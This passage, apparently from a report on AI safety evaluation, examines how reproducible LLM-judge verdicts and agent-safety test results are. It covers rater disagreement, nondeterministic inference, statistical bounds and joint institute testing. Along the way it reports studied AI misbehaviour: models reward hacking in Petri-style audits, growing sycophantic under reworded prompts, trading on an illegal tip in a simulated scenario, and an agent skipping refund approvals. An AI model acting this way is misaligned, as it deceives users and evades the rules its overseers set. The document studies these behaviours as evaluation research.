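There is a reasonable case that an auditor can ignore variation in a judge's reasons. If the published claim is about verdicts, it doesn't depend on the reasons. Many of the reasons are also compatible. A judge that finds a career statement action-oriented may cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and both quotations can be accurate. A human reviewer might also pick different examples on different days, and few people would object. In addition, a language model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict, so even a stable explanation could mislead.

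Shergadwala, by contrast, considers a judge that invents evidence worse than one whose verdicts flip, because people can at least see from the flips that something is wrong. If a judge records "compliant" and supports it with an invented word count, a human reviewer may trust the verdict because it seems to come with evidence. Shergadwala calls this a "corrupted" audit trail.

Explanations can also expose errors that a verdict alone would hide. Han and Kim tested judges on a criterion requiring that a response *not* ask the user for more information. One test response consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that the response should fail, and then returned the value for a pass. GPT-6 Luna also passed it but returned only a score, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had made the same mistake.

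Auditors should probably focus on reasons that cannot all be true. If a judge gives counts of 185 and 192 words for the same text, it cannot count dependably, and its verdicts will be unreliable for texts close to the word limit. Two accurate quotations are not evidence of such a fault. Comparing a reason with the record is also more informative than comparing it with the judge's other reasons, because a judge could give the same wrong count in every run.

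### When competent raters disagree

Careful people also reach different verdicts, and this doesn't necessarily mean that any of them made a mistake. The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a test of medical answers from language models. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a written criterion. Most responses had two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

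Differences between physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case. The criterion explained only about 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and to split on borderline ones.

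When a case lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds that raters disagreed were 2.55 times as high as in cases without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (odds ratio 1.01). Evaluators could therefore reduce disagreement by giving raters fuller cases, such as the whole conversation instead of a single reply. The effect would be modest, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

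A single rater may also find more than one verdict reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, a reviewer might think that "you may have further rights under consumer law" could count as legal advice under one reading of the rule but not under another. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", the reviewer has to pick one. Suppose the reviewers and the judge model all find both answers reasonable for 30 of 100 replies, but the reviewers always choose "no violation" and the judge always chooses "violation" for those replies. They will disagree on all 30 even though they understand the replies the same way.

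Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must choose a single answer, an evaluator cannot recover which answers they considered reasonable unless the instructions cover cases where several answers fit. Adding a "maybe" option for those cases solves the problem, as does letting raters select every answer they find reasonable.

This can change which judge model looks best. In a case study on toxic comments, the researchers had only forced choices, so they tried different assumptions about what share of raters who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to remove matched the human decisions best. If it was 30%, Mistral Small matched 84% of the human decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 55%. An evaluator cannot determine from the forced choices alone which assumption is correct.

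Disagreement among raters also complicates the claim that a judge model is as good as a person. Evaluators often measure how closely the judge matches the median of several people's ratings, then compare this with how closely the people match one another. This comparison favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than any one person's ratings.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this on three software benchmarks by also measuring how well each person matched the median of the others. One benchmark covers commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to code. GPT-4 and human raters judged how well each message gave the reason for the change. On the messages that people disputed most, GPT-4's ratings had an alpha of 0.63 with the human median, compared with 0.57 for a single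 person against the median of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing GPT-4's 0.63 with the agreement among the people, which was 0.40, would have exaggerated its advantage.

Selecting disputed items distorts the comparison further, because these are the items on which the human raters look least consistent. GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people on disputed summaries of code, but when He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, the human appeared to win by a similar margin. Across all items, the judges scored below the corrected human baseline on every criterion, although the gap for code readability was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

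Judges may agree more closely with people on narrower questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge model decided whether responses showed a particular violation listed in a rubric. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of responses, with a kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with individual people on 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71. Both comparisons are between individuals, which avoids the problem with medians. The sample was small, with only 30 responses for each pair of people.

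### Rubrics that narrow the spread

Better rubrics can make judge models agree more with people, though the same edit doesn't help every judge. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, edited the rubrics for two judge models and compared the results with existing human scores for essays and other tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which shows how similarly two raters rank the same items. On one set of essays, where GPT-4o scored each criterion in a separate request, adding three example essays and more context raised its agreement with people on the quality of ideas from 0.47 to 0.55. The same additions lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on word choice from 0.55 to 0.51. Overall, examples and context tended to increase agreement, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it.

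A bad rubric misleads people too. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators compared responses in 100 test cases, once with human-written rubrics and once with model-written ones. They struggled with the model-written rubrics, which suggests that the rubrics were a bigger problem than the judges' ability to reason. One model-written rubric put literal obedience to the user's instructions ahead of safety, which led to the acceptance of content that broke the policy.

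Han and Kim tested whether rewriting the clauses on which judge models disagree can repair a rubric without more human ratings. Following a plan fixed in advance, they split each rubric into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which the five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, alpha among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65. When the model rewrote the same number of other clauses, alpha was 0.57, so the choice of clauses mattered.

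The judges' agreement with the human experts did not detectably improve. Kendall's tau changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the model rewriting a clause had no information about which reading the human raters had in mind. Its rewrite may have led all five judges to the same reading, but not to the experts' reading. The same could happen with the shop's ban on legal advice. After a rewrite, every judge might accept a mention of "further rights under consumer law", although the shop's lawyer wrote the rule to prevent exactly that. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a small set of human ratings or the original instructions.

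## Whether a judge model can be made deterministic

In Shergadwala's study, judge models at temperature 0 almost always repeated their verdicts. On some records, though, a judge returns "pass" on one run and "fail" on the next with the record, rubric and prompt unchanged. Some of this variation is deliberate randomness, and some is rounding error that depends on how busy the server is. Providers also update and withdraw models.

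### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score z for every candidate token, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that when a judge is about to write its verdict, "pass" has a score of 2, "fail" has a score of 1, and every other token has negligible probability. The judge writes "pass" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1. "Temperature 0" therefore means that the program always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

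Greedy decoding makes verdicts more consistent, but the size of the effect depends on the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured the flip rate, or how often repeated verdicts differed. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini was still unstable on 7 of 29 questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%.

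Random sampling doesn't by itself prevent a judge model from reproducing its output. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed produces the same numbers. With a fixed seed, a judge at temperature 0.7 would repeat its output exactly if the scores it computes for possible next tokens stayed the same, but they change slightly from run to run.

### Rounding and server load

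Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 in that order, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. The lab took four numbers between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, together with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computer returned 102 different answers.

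A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms. The lab points out that a language model normally generates text without any operation that adds numbers in the order they arrive. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit. Both points count against a common explanation for why scores vary, which is that a GPU does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they arrive. Willison writes in a note also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that he had believed this explanation and found the lab's case against it convincing.

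The lab traced the variation to the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. GPU programs called *kernels* do the arithmetic, and they divide up their sums differently for small and large batches. Each processor core can handle whole sums in a large batch, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one sum among several cores and add the partial results. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which an evaluator cannot see or control. In one test, the lab computed the first row of a matrix product alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. Some entries in that row changed by as much as 1,669, though each was a sum of 4,096 products that could be as large as a million. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a *Deterministic Inference* mode whose developers also name varying batch sizes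 as the main cause.

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if its result for a request does not depend on the batch size. The lab achieved this by fixing the order of addition in the three operations that sum long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 to keep the available cores busy, and divide them differently when the load changes. The lab's method fixes the group size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always form three groups of 256 and one of 232.

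### A thousand answers to one prompt

The lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with publicly available weights, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

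That split was harmless because both birthplaces are correct, but a split in a judge's output can change the verdict. If the judge returns only a verdict, rounding can flip it only when "pass" and "fail" have almost equal scores. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found such flips in safety judges at temperature 0 and suggests that they may not be a defect, because they can reflect that a judge finds two responses about equally safe. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is more vulnerable to rounding, because two tokens may be nearly tied at any point in the reasoning, and a different word early on can lead to a different argument. Evaluators can't always avoid this by asking for the verdict alone, because some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*), no longer let users turn reasoning off.

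Batch-invariant kernels are slower. The lab sent 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, each for a reply of about 100 tokens. vLLM, another open-source program for running models, took 26 seconds in its default mode, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The lab had not put much effort into optimising the batch-invariant kernels.

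Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely, partly because they come from different set-ups. *LLM-42* (2026) ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency for its own system. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shapes of the calculations instead of making every kernel batch-invariant, and achieves 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. An evaluator who judges stored records overnight could probably accept even the larger slowdowns, but a company that serves the public from the same machines might not.

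### Availability in late 2026

People who run open-weight judges on their own hardware can now try a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced one for SGLang, based on the Thinking Machines kernels. vLLM also has one, which is still in beta and off by default, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. It runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have validated it on more than 30 models, including DeepSeek-R1.

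These modes work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of vLLM's mode and two of SGLang's. It compared raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch size and three other aspects of how a server handles a request, such as whether it reuses stored calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, all four had mismatches in every category. When only the batch varied, the best configuration for Gemma matched in 256 of 296 comparisons. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen words unchanged, so the mismatch rates overstate how often a verdict would flip.

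Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and memory reuse don't affect the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee applies to one fixed configuration. As Thinking Machines Lab notes, a different GPU or software version may produce different numbers, so an evaluator has to keep those fixed too.

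### Judges behind an API

An evaluator who uses a judge through a provider's programming interface (API) usually cannot control its kernels or batches. Anthropic's *Messages* reference states that even at temperature 0 results "will not be fully deterministic".

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often verdicts flipped for four judges that a Google cloud platform served at temperature 0. Each judge repeated every verdict ten times, and its version did not change during the study. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and benchmark. On the same benchmark as Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all. Ayyagari suspects rounding, batching and hardware changes, but did not isolate the cause.

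Unstable verdicts also affect tools that governments publish. In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev, an evaluation environment that puts its safety and red-teaming guides into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev called its judge model without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Tamba then called judges from two providers 690 times on seven items near the line between pass and fail. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%.

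Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not stop them. Tamba also set *top-k*, the number of highest-scoring tokens that the sampler may choose from, to 1. This forces greedy decoding, yet one or two of the seven items still flipped. The sampler could not have caused these flips, so the tokens' scores had probably changed between runs. A team relying on one run could therefore release a system that would have failed on the next. Because Tamba picked borderline items, the results don't measure how often aisev's verdicts are unstable overall.

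Tamba recommends publishing the score together with how often the judge's verdict changes between repeated runs. Another remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, which works for moderately unstable items. If a judge passes a reply in 80% of independent runs, the majority of five runs will pass it about 94% of the time. But if it passes the reply in only 50% of runs, the majority will still pass it 50% of the time.

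### Settings and models that disappear

Some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected requests at temperature 0 with an error, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports the same for Kimi K2.6. According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic removed both temperature and top-k from the latest version of its API in October 2026, so evaluators can no longer apply either of Tamba's remedies there.

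*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models graded the homework of 23 students five times. With GPT-4.1, which allows temperature 0, 65.2% of students got the same total every time. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, 13.0% did. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

A provider can also change the model behind a name. Ayyagari cites work by Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that ChatGPT's behaviour changed substantially over a few months. If an evaluator uses a judge's general name instead of a dated version, an update can change the verdicts even if the evaluator's own files stay the same. Dated versions are safer, but only while the provider offers them. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison when the platform withdrew an older Gemini model during the study. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet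 4.5, another of Ayyagari's judges, from its own platforms on 30 November 2026. The company gives at least 60 days' notice and preserves the weights of retired models, but it acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies.

### Is a frozen judge a mechanical check?

Suppose the shop's evaluator removes all of these causes. She downloads an open-weight judge, freezes its weights, rubric, prompt, seed, software and type of GPU, and runs it in a deterministic mode. The same conversation then always gets the same verdict on whether it breaks the ban on legal advice.

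This looks a lot like a mechanical check. The judge is now a function from record to verdict, and the evaluator exercises no judgement when she runs it. The judge's weights and code specify the procedure exactly, which most written procedures don't do. She may not understand the weights, but few people who run a word-count script have read the libraries it depends on.

However, a procedure can give the same verdict every time without applying any criterion. If someone tossed a coin for each of 400 stored conversations and saved the results, anyone who looked up a conversation would always get the same verdict. Similarly, if a judge would pass a borderline reply in half of its runs, fixing the seed can make its verdict repeatable, but which verdict it gives depends on the seed. At temperature 0, a judge that finds "pass" only slightly more likely than "fail" will pass the reply every time,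 just as it would if "pass" were far more likely.

Freezing the judge in this way would have stabilised all seven of Tamba's items, but it would also have hidden that they were borderline. The evaluator should therefore run the judge with many seeds before freezing it, and keep the split between "pass" and "fail" for each record.

A mechanical check also needs a criterion stated fully enough to determine the verdict on new cases in advance. The shop's criterion for the 200-word limit does this for every possible reply, and a developer could work out the verdict by hand. The judge's rubric doesn't determine whether "you may have further rights under consumer law" counts as legal advice. The frozen weights determine that verdict, but nobody can tell what it is without running the judge. Even after running it, the developer can't be sure that "you probably have further rights" would get the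 same verdict.

If the criterion is complete, someone else can rebuild the check from it. A second programmer could write a word counter in another language, and it would agree with the first on every reply. Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues compared three monitoring programs and found that they flagged identical records. A second evaluator who has only the judge's rubric must choose a model to act as the judge, and a different model may give different verdicts. Ayyagari tested 15 expectations about which of two models a judge would rank higher. Twelve held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that assessed them.

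The second evaluator could instead copy the weights and the whole set-up. She could then confirm the original verdicts, but the copy would repeat any mistake in the original. Someone who rebuilds a check from its written criterion might discover that the criterion is incomplete or that the first program applied it wrongly.

| Property | Word-count script | Frozen judge | Judge behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
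| Repeats its verdict on the same record | Yes | Yes, in the same set-up | Usually |
| Has a criterion stated in full | Yes | No | No |
| Someone else can rebuild it from the statement | Yes | No, but they can copy it | No, and they usually can't copy it |

The frozen judge's weights and code are a complete statement of a rule, but not of the shop's rule. If the shop's constraint were that "this model, run in this set-up, must return a pass", running the frozen judge would be a mechanical check of that constraint. The shop's actual constraint is that its agent must give no legal advice. The frozen judge still has to interpret that constraint, so using it remains judgement-based evaluation, even though it will interpret the same conversation the same way every time.

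## From verdicts on single runs to a claim about the system

Two laboratories can share a flawless refund check and still publish different results, because the shop's agent produces new conversations every time it runs.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the agent skips the approval in 1% of the conversations in which a customer asks for a large refund. If the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366. If two laboratories each run 100 such conversations with the same agent, the probability that one reports no violations and the other reports at least one is 2 × 0.366 × 0.634 ≈ 0.46, even if neither makes a mistake.

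"No violations seen" describes a sample. A claim about the agent needs an upper bound on its violation rate. After n clean runs, the usual 95% bound is the rate p at which a clean result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean runs the bound is 3.0%, and 3/n is a good approximation for larger tests. For a bound of 1%, solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the test requires 299 clean runs. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

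| Runs per laboratory | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1% | Chance that two laboratories disagree on "no violations seen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 46% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 0.01% |

Two laboratories that each do ten runs agree more often than two that each do 100, but only because the ten-run laboratories usually both miss the violations. Agreement between two small tests is therefore weak evidence that either test is good.

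A single violation in 100 runs raises the bound to 4.7%, and an evaluator who has seen one violation needs 473 runs to support a bound of 1%. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of completing a batch of 299 runs without a violation, but if the evaluator discards each failed batch and starts again, the chance of a clean batch within 14 attempts is better than even.

The count should include only runs in which the agent could have broken the rule. If 100 of 299 simulated customers ask for more than $500, a clean result supports a bound of 3% for large refunds, not 1%. The runs also have to be independent, and repeats of one scenario may not be. In an extreme case, the agent always breaks the rule in some scenarios and never in the others. If a laboratory then runs ten scenarios ten times each, the 100 runs provide no more evidence than ten would, and a clean result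 can't rule out that the agent breaks the rule in a quarter of all scenarios.

Repeating a scenario is more useful when the agent's behaviour varies between attempts. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two models attempted 79 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, and the other did so in 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so an evaluator with a fixed budget would probably learn more from new tasks than from a sixth attempt at the old ones.

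### The wording of the test

A violation rate also depends on how the evaluator phrases the test. In a five-day project in 2026, researchers tested 14 models on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model varied seven original prompts in 26 ways that kept the meaning but changed things like formatting, spelling or tone. The researchers ran each original 20 times and each variation four times, and judge models scored the responses.

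The researchers expected stronger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but the data showed neither pattern. Most changes had inconsistent effects across models and tests. In the sycophancy test, however, rewording a prompt shifted almost every model's scores more than repeating it did. Presenting the request as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones, though a few Llama models account for much of that trend. The experiment suggests that wording can matter, but it used too few starting prompts and repeats to estimate reliably how much.

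In a larger experiment, seven models from 2025 each played a stock trader who receives an illegal tip, in 36 rewritten versions of the scenario with 300 runs each. Llama 3.3 70B traded on the tip in 43% of runs when its fictional employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Chance would rarely move a rate measured over 300 runs by more than 6 percentage points. The GPT and Claude models refused under every wording.

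Prompts do not always matter this much. In the cybersecurity test, neither changing the agent's instructions nor removing individual tools had a significant effect on success. A higher temperature reduced success for only one of the two models. Since an evaluator can't tell in advance whether wording will matter, it makes sense to sample wordings as well as runs. The shop's customers will not all phrase a refund request the same way, so 300 runs spread over many phrasings are better evidence of how the system will handle their requests than 300 runs of a single phrasing.

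### When a model writes the test

Some evaluators have a language model invent the test conversations. In Petri, an open-source tool, an *auditor model* plays the user and the environment and tries to provoke a particular behaviour in the *target model*, the system under test. A judge model then scores the conversation. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the scores depend on what the auditor reads beforehand.

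The researchers paired two auditors with two targets on coding tasks and aimed for 20 audits in each condition. Depending on the condition, the auditor received no extra material, an open-source codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target's work on a related benchmark. Three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged their scores. The table gives the mean scores for *reward hacking*, defined here as using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task.

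| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Grok 4.5's mean score as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1. The 95% intervals for those two means are 1.07 to 1.65 and 8.67 to 9.42, so more audits would not have eliminated the difference.

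The transcripts accounted for little of the increase. Slater and colleagues got most of the effect by supplying only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, perhaps because it gave the auditor a better idea of what to provoke. Under a different description of reward hacking, transcripts made no difference, while a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. Neither transcripts nor codebases had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

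It is unclear why a codebase lowers the scores. The codebase may confine the auditor to a less promising scenario, in which case the test misses behaviour it should find. It may also make the scenario more realistic, and the target may cheat less when it is, in which case the lower score would be more valid.

Gautam and colleagues tried to measure how much of a score comes from the target and how much from the models that test it. Their tool, SimpleAudit, also uses an auditor, a target and a judge, but it fixes the scenarios, the rubric and the number of turns in advance. It converts the judge's severity grades into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. They ran it ten times per configuration on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. The targets were models of three sizes, each in a normal version and a version with its tendency to refuse requests removed.

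SimpleAudit separated the two versions well. With the more reliable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the normal version outscored a randomly chosen run of the altered one with probability 0.89 to 1.00, depending on the configuration. The target explained 0.52 of the variation in scores, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. These shares add up to more than 1 because each leaves out the variation that the other two factors explain. Changing the auditor can still change the result considerably. When GPT-5 was the auditor, even the safe models scored towards the bottom of the scale, and the differences between them nearly disappeared.

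Gautam and colleagues also report that scores settle after about ten runs. For normal models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The second figure overstates how settled the scores are, because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run shifts the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 / 9 ≈ 0.9. Two laboratories that each made ten fresh runs on the same eight scenarios would typically differ by about 8.3 × √(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 4 points. The researchers had only one set of scenarios, so they could not estimate how much another set would change the scores.

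### Several institutes, one test

In November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean government AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems and scored the answers mechanically, by exact match. Singapore first got 89.9% and the US got 96.4%. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers from replies and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

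On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK's score was 73.3 ± 0.4, Singapore's was 77.5 and the US's was 82.7 ± 0.3. The error margins don't include the effect of choosing another prompt, so they are far smaller than the gaps between institutes. A narrow interval around a violation rate can mislead for the same reason.

Later joint tests offer limited evidence about reproducibility. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise, although Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations in the one on agents. Seah and colleagues report results from a single run per model and language for the part of the agent exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

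*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of reproducibility so far. The Korean and Singaporean institutes tested three agents on the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios. In one, an agent has to process a refund without telling the customer about an internal risk flag. The institutes used the same judge model and criteria, and each ran every scenario ten times per agent. However, each built its own software, simulated the user differently and set its own limit on run length. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

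| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Six written by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software. This is true of agent B on Singapore's scenarios, where the two institutes' results differed by 23 points. With 60 runs per institute, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 18 points. The gap arose because the agent completed the tasks correctly more often in Singapore's set-up, not because it handled data differently. Its data handling was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

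The other five pairs of figures are within 5 points of each other, which is closer agreement than the researchers' conclusion suggests. But 60 runs per institute are too few to reliably detect a real difference of 10 points, and different tests can produce similar totals. When Korea ran agent C on its own scenarios, the agent never reached the step being judged for 19.1% of the safety criteria, compared with 2.5% when Singapore ran it on the same scenarios. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that hit its length limit, while Korea excluded none.

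### The network's guidance

In July 2026 the network, now renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The network advises evaluators to run each test item several times, document temperature and other settings, and expect some variation even at temperature 0. It recommends recording the model's version and provider and the exact version of the evaluation code, and keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also recommends comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with human verdicts and publishing results with an uncertainty interval.

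Evaluators who adjust their prompts should reserve some of the items for the final result, as a rule of thumb 20 to 30%, and tune only on the rest. Otherwise they may publish a score that holds only for the items they tuned on.

The network lets evaluators set the number of repeats according to their budget. Its guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, adversarial testing, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although the network notes that many of the practices apply to agents too. The shop's refund test falls outside the guidance both because it tests an agent and because it measures how likely that agent is to break a rule.

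### Exact repetition and statistical reproducibility

*Exact repetition* means getting the same records and verdicts again. The shop's evaluator could do this by rerunning the refund check on stored logs, or by freezing the agent, the simulated customer and the tools so that they produce the same conversations. This is a good way to find mistakes in the code, but it adds no new evidence about the agent because the conversations are identical each time.

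*Statistical reproducibility* means that a second laboratory draws new runs from the same documented conditions and gets a compatible rate. The two sets of verdicts will differ, so the laboratories need a rule for what counts as compatible. "No significant difference" is too lenient a rule for small tests. If one laboratory finds no violations in 100 runs and another finds four, a standard test would not show a significant difference, because even if both tested the same agent under the same conditions, all four violations would fall in one laboratory about 12% of the time. But the shop would probably care whether its agent never breaks the refund rule or breaks it 4% of the time.

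For someone else to attempt this kind of reproduction, a report has to state:

- which situations the claim covers, and how the evaluator chose the scenarios and wordings;
- the number of scenarios, the runs per scenario, and how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to break the rule;
- the versions and settings of the agent, its tools, any simulated user or auditor model, and the judge, including how often the judge changes its verdict;
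- the planned number of runs, along with every retry, exclusion and abandoned batch;
- the number of violations and an interval for the rate, with the sources of variation that the interval covers;
- the largest difference between laboratories that would still count as agreement, chosen before testing.

Suppose the shop's evaluator runs 300 different scenarios once each, all with a request for more than $500, and finds no violation. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is then 1.0%. A second laboratory draws 300 new scenarios in the same way and finds two violations. That rate, 0.7%, is compatible with the bound. Nine violations would be hard to explain by chance, because an agent with a true rate of 1% produces nine or more in 300 runs less than 0.5% of the time. The laboratories would then have to compare their scenarios, settings and logs, as the three institutes did with their mathematics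 scores.

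## What an outside auditor needs

The three institutes could trace their disagreement over mathematics scores because they had one another's code and logs. An outside auditor of a commercial system often starts with a percentage in a published report and a paragraph on how the developer obtained it. Much of the case for reproducible safety evaluation comes from what that auditor would need in order to check the percentage.

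### The argument from audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an international standard for auditors, define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and comparing it with a set of requirements. If the audit is to be independent, the case for reproducibility runs as follows:

1. An auditor's conclusion should not depend on the developer's word.
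2. The only ways to avoid this are to redo the evaluation or to trace its verdicts back to the evidence.
3. An auditor can redo or trace an evaluation only if the evaluator fixed the criterion beforehand and kept the evidence, and the auditor can get both.

So an auditor needs a fixed criterion and available evidence. The check doesn't have to be mechanical, and a second evaluator doesn't even have to get the same result, because an auditor may trace the verdicts instead of redoing the work. A reviewer's courtesy ratings for the shop's agent would be auditable if she wrote her rubric first and kept the conversations and her reasons. Anyone who argues that auditing requires mechanical checking also has to argue that tracing a person's judgement is not good enough.

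### How much an auditor can take on trust

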